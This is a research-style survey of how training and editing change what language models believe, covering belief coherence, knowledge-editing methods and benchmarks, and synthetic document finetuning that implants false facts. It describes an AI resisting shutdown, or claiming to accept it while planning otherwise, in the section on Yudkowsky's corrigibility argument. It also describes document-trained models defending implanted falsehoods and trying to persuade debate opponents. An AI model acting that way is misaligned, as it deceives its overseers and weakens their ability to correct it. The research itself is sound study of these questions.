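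With C at 0.05, the model can't coherently keep A at 0.95 and B at 0.90, but the inequality doesn't determine which to lower or by how much. The model could restore coherence by cutting only B, to 0.10, cutting only A, to 0.15, or lowering both to 0.525.

The choice between them depends on how A and B are related. Suppose the model treats them as independent. Before training, it then gives a 9.5% chance that recipes give 350°F and are wrong, a 4.5% chance that they give another temperature and are right, and a 0.5% chance that they give another temperature and are wrong. If training made the model rule out 350°F entirely, only these three cases would remain. Only A is true in the first case and only B in the second, so A would fall to about two thirds and B to just under one third. Recipe books would lose most of their credibility, whereas the entrenchment ranking would have protected it.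 Both results are defensible, so it is hard to mark either one wrong in a test.

### Yudkowsky's arithmetic argument

A model that trusts recipes about everything except cakes has an exception inside a general rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that some exceptions of this kind will fail in a very capable AI. His subject is *corrigibility*, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down even when this interferes with its goals. The argument runs roughly as follows:

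1. Questions about how the world works have something like a single right answer. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects it in a way that fits easily with everything else it has learned.
2. Goals get no such correction. Many different sets of goals are coherent, and a system can satisfy its training on every case tested while wanting something its developers would reject.
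3. A fairly simple core of general reasoning explains why intelligent systems work in so many areas. Once a system has that core, its abilities extend far beyond its training. No equally simple core exists for good goals.
4. Corrigibility conflicts with this core, because a system that has been shut down can't achieve almost any goal. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". MIRI tried to define a coherent agent that would allow its own shutdown without seeking it, and failed.
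5. Training corrigibility is therefore unlike giving a system an opinion on something about which it was neutral. It is like taking a system that has learned the general structure of arithmetic and teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555.
6. Such training may work on problems like those in the training data, but it will very probably break on new problems far from them.

The fifth step depends on how badly a single exception, 222 + 222 = 555, fits with ordinary arithmetic. The usual rules still give 222 + 222 = 444, so 444 would have to equal 555. Subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111, and dividing by 111 gives 0 = 1, so every number equals every other. A system can avoid this only by giving up some of the usual rules. It could, without contradiction, define an addition that differs from the ordinary one only in this case. But 222 + 221 + 1 would then be 444 or 555 depending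 on which pair it added first, so a system that needed to count objects would soon go back to ordinary addition.

### The reply that one answer can stand apart

A system could keep correct arithmetic and learn a special answer for one question. Asked for 222 + 222, it would give 555, as a person might give a password. When ordering chairs for two halls of 222 seats, it would still order 444. This satisfies the training, and the wrong answer doesn't spread because the system never uses it to work anything out.

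The reply undermines the idea that a trained exception must damage the reasoning around it, but it doesn't help a developer who wanted the system to act on the exception. Yudkowsky fears a system that says "I accept being shut down" but plans on some other basis. The cake model would be doing the same thing if it said 450°F without believing it and set the oven to 350°F.

His first step also assumes that experience can correct the error. Once its developer stops training it, a model learns nothing lasting from a burnt cake, so its exception could persist for as long as people use the model. The correction would have to happen within a conversation, when the model works through a problem and reaches the old answer by another route.

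### Uncertain and evaluative conclusions

In arithmetic every step is certain, so a model that rejects a conclusion has no uncertain premise to give up. Most conclusions that a developer might want a model to reject rest on weaker premises. If A and B each had a probability of 0.7, coherence would require only that P(C) be at least 0.4, and forcing it down to 0.05 would require lowering the premises' probabilities by a total of at least 0.35, instead of 0.80. If each had a probability of 0.5, neither would have to change, provided the model gave a probability of at most 0.05 to both being true.

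Long arguments are easier still to reject. For *n* premises that jointly entail C,

$$P(C) \geq P(A_1) + \dots + P(A_n) - (n-1).$$

Ten premises at 0.95 each guarantee only that C has a probability of at least 0.5. The model can bring C down to 0.05 by lowering every premise to 0.905, and a reader would find any one of these changes unremarkable. So, unlike in the 222 + 222 case, a model can coherently reject the conclusion of a long, speculative argument without saying anything very strange about its parts.

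Yudkowsky's own view that many sets of goals are coherent weakens the arithmetic analogy for evaluative conclusions. If he is right, a model trained to deny that chocolate cake is better than carrot cake may have moved from one coherent set of preferences to another. He compares the arithmetic exception only to conclusions on which the core of reasoning is not neutral.

But evaluative conclusions are usually connected to other conclusions too. Suppose someone claims that a bakery should stop using palm oil because producing it destroys forests. A model can accept every fact about forests and still reject this claim by giving forests less weight. To be consistent, it should then also give them less weight in questions about timber and paper. If it rejects only the palm oil claim, it has made an unexplained exception unless there is a relevant difference between the cases.

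The arithmetic comparison therefore fits best when many independent lines of reasoning lead to the conclusion the developer wants the model to reject. Yudkowsky thinks avoiding shutdown is such a conclusion, because nearly every goal supports it. Someone who doubts that trained models pursue goals in that way has less reason to accept the comparison.

### Whether training against unwanted answers must damage logic

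A related dispute concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model based on people's judgements of its answers. In *AI #33: Cool New Interpretability Paper* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an OpenAI model that could play chess at a rating of about 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player. It had the same underlying model as ChatGPT but had not gone through RLHF. A commentator called Lumpen took ChatGPT's much worse chess as strong evidence that RLHF harms reasoning. Lumpen had earlier argued that if training penalises consistency and logical consequences, the harm will spread beyond the sensitive questions that prompted the penalty.

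Mowshowitz found the mechanism plausible and stated it more strongly. He thought that training a model to avoid damaging answers "necessarily" also trains it against accurate beliefs and logical consistency in general, unless the developer takes highly specialised steps to prevent it. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that RLHF is crude and changes much more of the model than it needs to. The commenter thought later methods could get the same results with less damage, even if some loss of good reasoning is unavoidable.

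The chess result doesn't settle this, because RLHF changes many things about a model at once and the comparison can't isolate the effect of training it to reject true or well-supported claims. Mowshowitz himself had come to think that Google's Bard, another weak chatbot, was weak mainly because Google had used a small model.

The cake probabilities show why "necessarily" is too strong. A developer who rewards the model for putting C at 0.05 while it keeps A at 0.95 and B at 0.90 is rewarding incoherence. If the training also lowers A or B, or gives the model a reason to doubt recipes, the result can be coherent. Even when training rewards incoherence, the effect does not have to spread, because the model may learn an isolated answer about cakes. The danger Mowshowitz describes is real where developers reward only the final answer, but its size has to be measured.

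### Why model edits are hard to judge as belief revision

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 problems with treating a change to a model as belief revision. Several concern how to decide which answers are correct after the change. If a reliable source says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and nobody can say what probability a model should give each option. This problem is especially likely when a claim is denied without a replacement. For example, a statement that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street leaves open where he or she lives instead.

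The right response also depends on what the model already believes. Suppose you have seen every object in the world but one, and all the ravens were black. If the last object is a green apple, you can be certain that all ravens are black. If billions of objects were still unseen, the same apple would be almost no evidence for that conclusion. A tester who doesn't know a model's other beliefs may therefore mistake a reasonable conclusion for a bad one. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on model editing that had checked those beliefs.

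A typical edit also comes without a source or supporting evidence. When a model is edited to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London", it gets only the new answer, whereas a person told the same thing could ask who said so. Some consequences are hard even for experts to label. For example, learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but it is unclear by how much.

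Another problem is that the model may represent the beliefs of many authors rather than hold its own, which would make it unclear whose belief the edit changes. An edit may also raise the probability of the words "450°F" without changing the model's stated confidence.

The most basic worry is that the model may never have learned to revise beliefs. Its original training teaches it to predict a fixed body of text, which doesn't require it to adjust to new information, so there is little reason to expect a few more steps of the same training to make it revise its beliefs rationally. Hase and colleagues mention one contrary finding, that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative.

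To get a proper answer key, they built a small artificial world. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database, and made some facts depend on others, so that where someone studied affected their likely occupation. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and trained a model with 83 million parameters on them from scratch. A separate statistical program counted the same sentences and worked out what an ideal reasoner should believe. For a person *s*, a possible occupation *d* and possible places of education *u*, it calculated

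$$P(d \mid s) = \sum_u P(d \mid u)\,P(u \mid s).$$

Each edit counted as a stated number of new observations, so the program could recalculate every probability exactly. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the edit and compared its probabilities with the program's.

One edit changed where a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied. The ideal reasoner's best guess at her occupation then changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model's did not. Across all the edits that should have changed a dependent answer like this one, the model gave the new fact correctly 100% of the time and the dependent fact correctly 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed. The average gap between the model's probability for the dependent fact and the ideal reasoner's grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

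So the edits changed the target but not its consequences. The result is clear because the right answers are known exactly, but the model was tiny. It didn't appear to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and its probabilities for logically related sentences were incoherent before any edit. Edits to larger models trained on ordinary text may change more of the consequences.

### When support for a belief is withdrawn

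Giving up a premise doesn't always mean giving up the conclusion. If the cake model learned that standard recipes don't use 350°F, it could still accept 350°F because of test bakes. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models can tell, within a conversation, when losing a premise requires giving up the conclusion and when it doesn't.

In their simplest task, the model chooses between three candidates. A candidate with priority wins, and otherwise the highest score wins. In one example, A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority, so the model should pick B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. This is a contraction, which removes the statement without disqualifying B. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. In other cases a different candidate has the highest score,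 so the answer should change.

Ten models of 4 to 32 billion parameters all answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they averaged 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. They often dropped the conclusion along with one of its supports. Confusion about the task doesn't explain this gap, because it should have lowered both scores. In some written explanations, a model removed the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two.

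A short chain of thought raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding an average of 3.2 percentage points across this task and three others. The same weakness appeared in two sets of logic problems, although the models had got many of those wrong from the start. In the remaining task, which involved tracking changing situations, direct answers were worse when the answer should change.

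The models also differed widely. On the simple task, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in 17.1% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 91.1%, so the average isn't a fixed limit of language models.

Fine-tuning on the same kind of problem worked far better than instructions. It raised Qwen3-14B's score from 17.1% to 99.8%. In cases where the answer should stay the same, it improved five models' scores across the four tasks by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 percentage points. But training on the simple task alone improved those scores on the other three by only 2.0 to 6.0 points, and Llama-3.1-8B got worse at two of them. Park and colleagues could not tell whether the models had learned to reassess evidence or only the patterns of each task.

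These changes happened within a conversation, and a model that drops a conclusion too readily there might still keep it when a developer changes the model's weights. The poor transfer is the more useful result for someone training a model to reject a conclusion, because examples of how to adjust beliefs about cakes may teach the model very little about adjusting its other beliefs.

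## How far a single edited fact spreads

In Hase and colleagues' small artificial world, edits almost never corrected the facts that depended on them. In other researchers' similar tests on larger models trained on ordinary text, edits did spread, but often to the wrong facts. These researchers call deliberately changing a chosen fact *knowledge editing*, and the changes it implies for related facts its *ripple effect*.

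### How locate-and-edit methods work

A locate-and-edit method finds the weights that seem to hold a fact and changes only those. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known early one, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, say with Paris.

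To find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, keeps such facts, the researchers ran it three times on each of 1,000 statements:

1. They ran it normally and recorded its activations.
2. They added random noise to the subject's name, which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. They kept the noise but restored one activation from the normal run, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

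The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the *feed-forward modules*, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time. Meng and colleagues concluded that these modules, in the middle layers, retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

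ROME treats one weight matrix *W* in such a module as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key *k*∗ is the module's average activity at the end of "Space Needle" across a set of short random texts. The method then searches for a value *v*∗ that makes the model answer "Paris". While searching, it also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model doesn't start treating the tower as some other kind of thing. The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

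$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Multiplying the new matrix by *k*∗ gives exactly *v*∗. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys already in use, and the edit uses it to keep changes to their values small.

This calculation doesn't include what would follow from the Space Needle being in Paris, so any spread to other facts is a by-product. Even the reversed sentence can need its own edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced ROME's successor MEMIT, gives the example of "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", which have to be processed separately.

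MEMIT writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces the new fact in exactly, while MEMIT accepts a small error on it in exchange for less damage elsewhere. It looks for the change Δ that minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2,$$

where *K*₁ and *V*₁ are the keys and values of the new facts, and *K*₀ and *V*₀ are those of facts to preserve.

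Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced the algorithm that Slocum and colleagues used, which replaces this compromise with a constraint. They estimate *K*₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and multiply every change by a matrix *P* chosen so that *PK*₀ = 0. Then

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 = V_0,$$

and the preserved facts keep their values however large the edit is. In practice the product is only close to zero, because a real model leaves almost no direction completely unused.

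After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. But with AlphaEdit, the model's score on similar facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) got nearly the same figures in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, but found that the method's advantage was uneven on newer models and that its performance declined after about 5,000 edits. They also note that the guarantee covers only the sample of facts used to compute *P*. Slocum and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's edits were shallow on their tests of belief depth.

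### RippleEdits

Early tests of editing asked whether the model gave the new answer in several wordings and whether unrelated facts survived. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, added questions about the consequences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits built from Wikidata. Half are real facts that were recent at the time and half are false. One of the false edits gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and it illustrates all six criteria:

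| Criterion | What the edited model should say |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas Carminowe's siblings include Prince. |
| Compositionality I (facts about the new object) | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's. |
| Compositionality II (facts that lead to the subject) | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe. |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling. |
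| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling. |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person as before. |

The researchers tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. The models had 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, and not every method was tested on every model. The researchers counted only successful edits, and only questions whose original facts the model could produce before the edit, so missing knowledge couldn't explain a failure.

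The editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. They always scored at least 86.8% on aliases, but did much worse on the other tests. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% for logical generalisation, about 38% for each kind of compositionality, and 37.6% for relation specificity. The last score means that a model that knew who Prince's mother was would often get this wrong after an edit about his siblings.

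Famous subjects were harder to edit consistently. ROME's score for logical generalisation on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for famous ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because an edit to a famous subject affects more facts.

The researchers read 200 failures by a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model edited with ROME. In 20.5% of them, the model gave the old answer. In 45%, it avoided answering, with text such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a different wrong answer or produced unrelated text. A failure to update a related fact is therefore weak evidence that the model still holds the old belief.

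Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. This beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. GPT-3, which they could test only this way, averaged 78% to 90%. So LLaMA could work out many of the consequences of a fact given in the prompt, but ROME's edit didn't let it use the fact in the same way.

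### MQuAKE

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains, using questions that need two to four linked facts. In one case, they edited a model to say that James Watt created the film character WALL-E and that the University of Glasgow is headquartered in Beijing. They then asked which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. The answer should change from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing, because Watt worked for the university.

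These are the results for GPT-J when the researchers edited the facts for one case at a time:

| Method | Cases where the model recalls every single fact | Linked questions right | Linked questions right with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

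After MEMIT edits, GPT-J could state every fact it needed in nine cases out of ten, but it answered only 7% of the questions that required linking those facts, even though a case counted as right if the model answered any one of three wordings correctly. The unedited model also missed most of these questions when it could state all the facts, so part of the difficulty is that GPT-J was already bad at linking facts.

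ROME's score more than doubled when the model wrote out its steps, probably because it could then state the edited fact before using it. Zhong and colleagues extended this approach with MeLLo, which leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits as text. The model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each, looks up the closest stored edit and changes its answer if the two conflict. With this method, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the linked questions correctly, and the stronger GPT-3.5 answered 52.1%. GPT-3.5's score fell to 30.9% when the store held the edits for 3,000 cases.

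*PokeMQA* (2023) extended the test with a measure that also checks the intermediate answers, so a model can't get credit for answering "Beijing" if those are wrong. In September 2024 Zhong and colleagues corrected their main set of questions, in which some edits had contradicted others.

### Why some facts move together

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for something inside the model that would predict which facts change together. Their measure uses the *gradient* of an answer's probability, a list with one number per weight saying how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability. For a fact *x* with question *q*ₓ and answer *a*ₓ, and a related fact *y*,

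$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big),$$

where θ stands for the weights. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common.

A short calculation shows why this should matter. Suppose training takes a small step of size η along the gradient for *x*. To a first approximation, the probability of the other answer then changes by

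$$\Delta P(a_y \mid q_y) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y).$$

Training a model to give one answer also makes a second answer more likely if the gradients for the two answers are similar. The second answer's probability hardly changes if the gradients are unrelated, even when it logically should.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 with ROME and MEMIT and compared GradSim with how well the edits spread on RippleEdits questions. The correlation reached 0.85, but it wasn't significant for facts that should have stayed the same. They didn't alter GradSim to see whether the spread changed, so the link may not be causal.

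They also studied three failures, using an edit that makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- *Negation.* Given "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited models still answered "Syria". The plain and negated statements had very similar gradients, and their probabilities rose almost in step.
- *Over-rippling.* Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, a model might also answer "Syria". The gradient for this wrong answer was closer to the edit's than the gradient for "Arabic" was.
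- *Transfer between languages.* An edit made in English or Chinese often had little effect in the other language, even in a model built for both. The similarities were mostly near zero.

The explanation in the paper's abstract, that low similarity caused all three failures, doesn't fit the negation result. The calculation above fits all three. An edit affects whatever shares weights with it, and a sentence shares many weights with its negation.

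Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a cheaper measure that needs no gradients. It takes the model's activations **h** at the last token of each fact's subject, in the deepest of the layers that seem to store facts, and compares them:

$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j) = \cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j).$$

Baser and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited one for each of three models. Across five editing methods, CLaRE's rank correlation with the size of the change in the unedited fact was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. These figures may make CLaRE look better than it is, because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes, and a second analysis in the same paper gives lower correlations for Llama 3. Qin and colleagues measured whether a related fact changed correctly, while Baser and colleagues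 measured only how much an unedited fact changed.

CLaRE adds a map of how facts are linked inside a model, regardless of their meaning. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship was closely linked to 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the collection. One cluster held 1,149 facts about 397 different subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different people or things. A control claim that a person would consider unrelated to the target may therefore be close to it inside the model. A developer could use such a map to pick some control claims close to the target and others far from it.

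### Attempts to make edits spread correctly

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but the edits damaged 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit made slightly more of the correct changes (66.8%) but damaged 71.2% of the other facts, so its guarantee against such damage evidently doesn't cover the facts closest to an edit.

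Huang and colleagues argue that a method has to plan for both at once. Facts that should change together need compatible new values if their keys are close, and a fact that should stay the same is at risk if its key is close to one that the edit changes. Their method, joint neighbourhood optimisation, chooses a value *v*ᵢ for the edited fact and each of its consequences by minimising

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1+d_i)\lVert v_i - Wk_i \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2.$$

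The first term makes each value produce its new answer *o*ᵢ\*. The second keeps each value near the old one, more strictly when *d*ᵢ shows that its key is close to that of a fact to preserve. The third discourages very different values for facts whose keys are close together, as measured by *s*ᵢⱼ. Before changing the weights, the method checks whether the planned values produce the intended answers and abandons the edit if too many fail, which happened for 3.7% of the edits in one test.

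On Llama 3, logical generalisation was 72.1%, compared with 63.1% for the best competing method, and relation specificity was 72.4%, compared with 58.7%. However, the edit itself succeeded 96.2% of the time instead of about 99%. Removing the third term cut logical generalisation to 61.2%, and removing the second cut relation specificity to 56.1%, so each term seems to improve a different measure.

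The method uses logical rules to list an edit's consequences in advance, then writes them in as further edits. The rival methods received the same lists, so these scores don't show that a model can work out consequences for itself. To use the method on the cake model, a developer would first have to list the smart oven and the bakery's maintenance budget among the consequences.

Another approach is to give the model more than a bare fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models on stories that put the new facts in context. Models trained on isolated facts instead scored clearly lower, especially on questions that required applying the new knowledge. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trained a model to write out its reasoning from the edited fact before answering.

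The strongest alternative to all these methods is still to put the new fact in the prompt. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, compared twelve editing methods with a simple system that looks up relevant facts and adds them to the question. Many earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer token by token and checked each prediction, which hides errors that build up when a model writes freely. In this study, the models wrote their own answers. Methods that changed the weights transferred poorly and largely lost the ability to link several facts, and the lookup system beat them in every setting.

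A follow-up by an overlapping team, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, reached the same verdict and offers an explanation. A model's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts them by *c* in a direction where the *n* recorded samples have a spread of σ (a singular value), the relative disturbance is

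$$R = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\lvert c \rvert}{\sigma}.$$

In directions where σ is tiny, even a small shift can exceed the model's normal range, and Ren and colleagues found that a single edit often did this in many directions. They show that these fragile directions exist but don't assume that the directions carry anything important, and the evidence linking them to lost abilities is correlational.

Fewer tests have used reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The comparison by He and colleagues that favoured lookup included one with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. *CRANE* (2026) studied reasoning models that also take images and found failures missed by the usual measures, which score only the answer. It proposes checking whether the chain of thought uses the right intermediate fact.

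### From replacing an answer to rejecting one

The benchmarks test whether a model can infer what follows from the new object in an edited fact. A bare denial supplies no new object, so many of the questions would have no right answer, and "unknown" may be the best reply. RippleEdits counts that reply as a failure, and it made up almost half of the failures by LLaMA edited with ROME. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how well a bare denial would spread.

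*ThinkEval* (2025) suggests a test that doesn't need a replacement fact. It checks whether someone could still deduce the old fact, within a chosen number of steps, from what the edited model still accepts. Suppose a model denies that cakes should be baked at 350°F but still says that standard recipes give 350°F and that standard recipes are right. It would fail in one step. The test detects the conflict but doesn't specify which of the two claims about recipes the model should give up.

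Moral conclusions may be better suited to editing than simple denials of fact, because a verdict such as "acceptable" has an obvious opposite. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements, using the phrase that describes an action as the subject.

The negation result is the most worrying one for rejection training. Qin and colleagues edited in a new answer and did not train denials, but the same mechanism could undermine training on denials. Training that makes "350°F" less likely after "The right temperature for a cake is" may also make it less likely after "The wrong temperature for a cake is", where a model that had really rejected that answer would produce it more often. A developer can check for this easily by testing both prompts.

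The calculation behind GradSim applies to fine-tuning at least as well as to ROME, since fine-tuning consists of many small steps along gradients. The percentages apply less well. Fine-tuning was the worst method in the MQuAKE comparison, but Zhong and colleagues trained only one layer, on bare statements of the edited facts. A developer who trains a model to reject a conclusion usually changes far more of the model and uses many varied examples, some of which may argue for the denial or state its consequences.

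## When training on documents changes what a model believes

Most of those edits gave a model only a new answer. Synthetic document finetuning also gives it a world in which the answer makes sense, because the documents can include arguments for the claim and describe its consequences. Wang and colleagues generate all the documents from a *universe context*, their term for a description of the false world that runs to several paragraphs and includes background, supporting reasons and some consequences. For the cake model, one key fact drawn from it might be "professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F". A language model would then write and revise textbook passages, news articles and other documents that mention this fact, averaging about 500 tokens each.

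Slocum and colleagues put a tag in front of each of these documents, mix them with web pages, and exclude the tag from the training loss. The model learns to write about hot ovens after the tag, which makes it less likely to do so elsewhere.

The universe context can settle questions that an edit leaves open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the Earth's year might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same, and the universe context can specify which. In the cake case, it can specify whether standard recipes give 450°F, or give 350°F and are wrong, so the model doesn't have to work out which premise to drop.

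The documents are also written very differently from a chatbot's answers. If a model trained on an invented textbook containing the 450°F claim later recommends that temperature to a user, it has used the claim in a different kind of text. That is better evidence of belief than repeating an answer it was trained to give.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter chat model. They sorted the facts into four classes by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned. Two of the classes depend on the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its original training text ends.

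| Class | Example of an implanted claim | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. | Reports of the true event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Technical knowledge, if the model thinks to apply it |
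| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Basic science |

Wang and colleagues had counted the false baking advice as egregious.

Slocum and colleagues compared document training with two other methods, prompting and AlphaEdit, and tried to make each work as well as possible. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence claims and edited them into the model one by one.

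Prompting and document training both led the model to use the false facts in practical tasks, though much less often when the facts were egregious. Both methods also affected its answers about consequences and its *Fermi estimates* (rough calculations of unknown quantities). One implanted fact was that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the model trained on documents recommended more psychology and cited the invented research of a Dr Elena Marconi. The model edited with AlphaEdit weighed psychology against traditional finance courses without mentioning the claim.

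AlphaEdit did badly on all these tests. It identifies a subject by the activations at the subject's last token, which also carry information about everything earlier in the sentence. A complicated claim needs a lot of context, so the edit attaches the new value to that context as well as to the subject. Adding more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help.

These scores leave out answers that the judging model found ambiguous. If training made a model vaguer about oven temperatures, the vague answers would not lower its score. The scores for events after the cutoff are also hard to interpret, because the researchers chose surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the untrained model often found the false version more plausible.

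### Debate and longer reasoning

Document-trained models defended the false claims much better than models given only a system prompt, which often abandoned the claims when challenged. Telling a document-trained model that its training had included something false, and that it should reason from first principles, lowered its belief only slightly. In debates with a second model, the document-trained models kept most of their false beliefs and often tried to persuade their opponent, using supporting details from the universe context.

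A model trained only to repeat "450°F" would have to invent reasons for it when challenged. The document-trained models had learned reasons along with the claim, so their false arguments don't necessarily show rationalisation. It is still unclear whether the belief depended on those reasons. A researcher could test this by persuading a model that the reasons are wrong and checking whether it still believes the claim.

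Egregiously false facts held up worse, as with the model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors. Wang and colleagues had found the same split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the inverse cube law in a physics problem but chose the inverse square law when shown a description of each and asked which was more likely to be true. Both models had evidently kept the true law and recalled it when asked whether the false one was right, a question that an ordinary physics problem doesn't raise.

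Slocum and colleagues also tested whether more thinking would weaken belief in implanted false facts, using six such facts in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. They asked the model to reason in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question more rigorously, or to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also forced it to use a set number of tokens. None of this consistently reduced its belief. In any one class of fact, the model switched between the false fact and the truth partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it switched, it tended to move towards the truth on egregious facts and away from it on plausible ones.

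The experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, a short chain of thought by current standards, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had never rewarded the model for questioning its firm beliefs, and a model rewarded for doing so might do better.

### What the probes found

Document training did well on the ordinary truth probe for every class of facts except the most egregious. The probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, so the model didn't just represent both as true.

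The stricter probe, whose training examples included other implanted facts, detected more of the implanted falsehoods. It detected none of the false events after the cutoff and two of the five before it. It generally distinguished the subtle and egregious falsehoods from real knowledge, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved them.

The probe results fit the behaviour fairly well. Both suggest that document training works best where there is little to overwrite, so it may work poorly for a developer who wants a model to reject something it has read thousands of times. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the untrained model gave to the false answer accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The untrained model's rating of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a much weaker predictor.

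### What makes the documents persuasive

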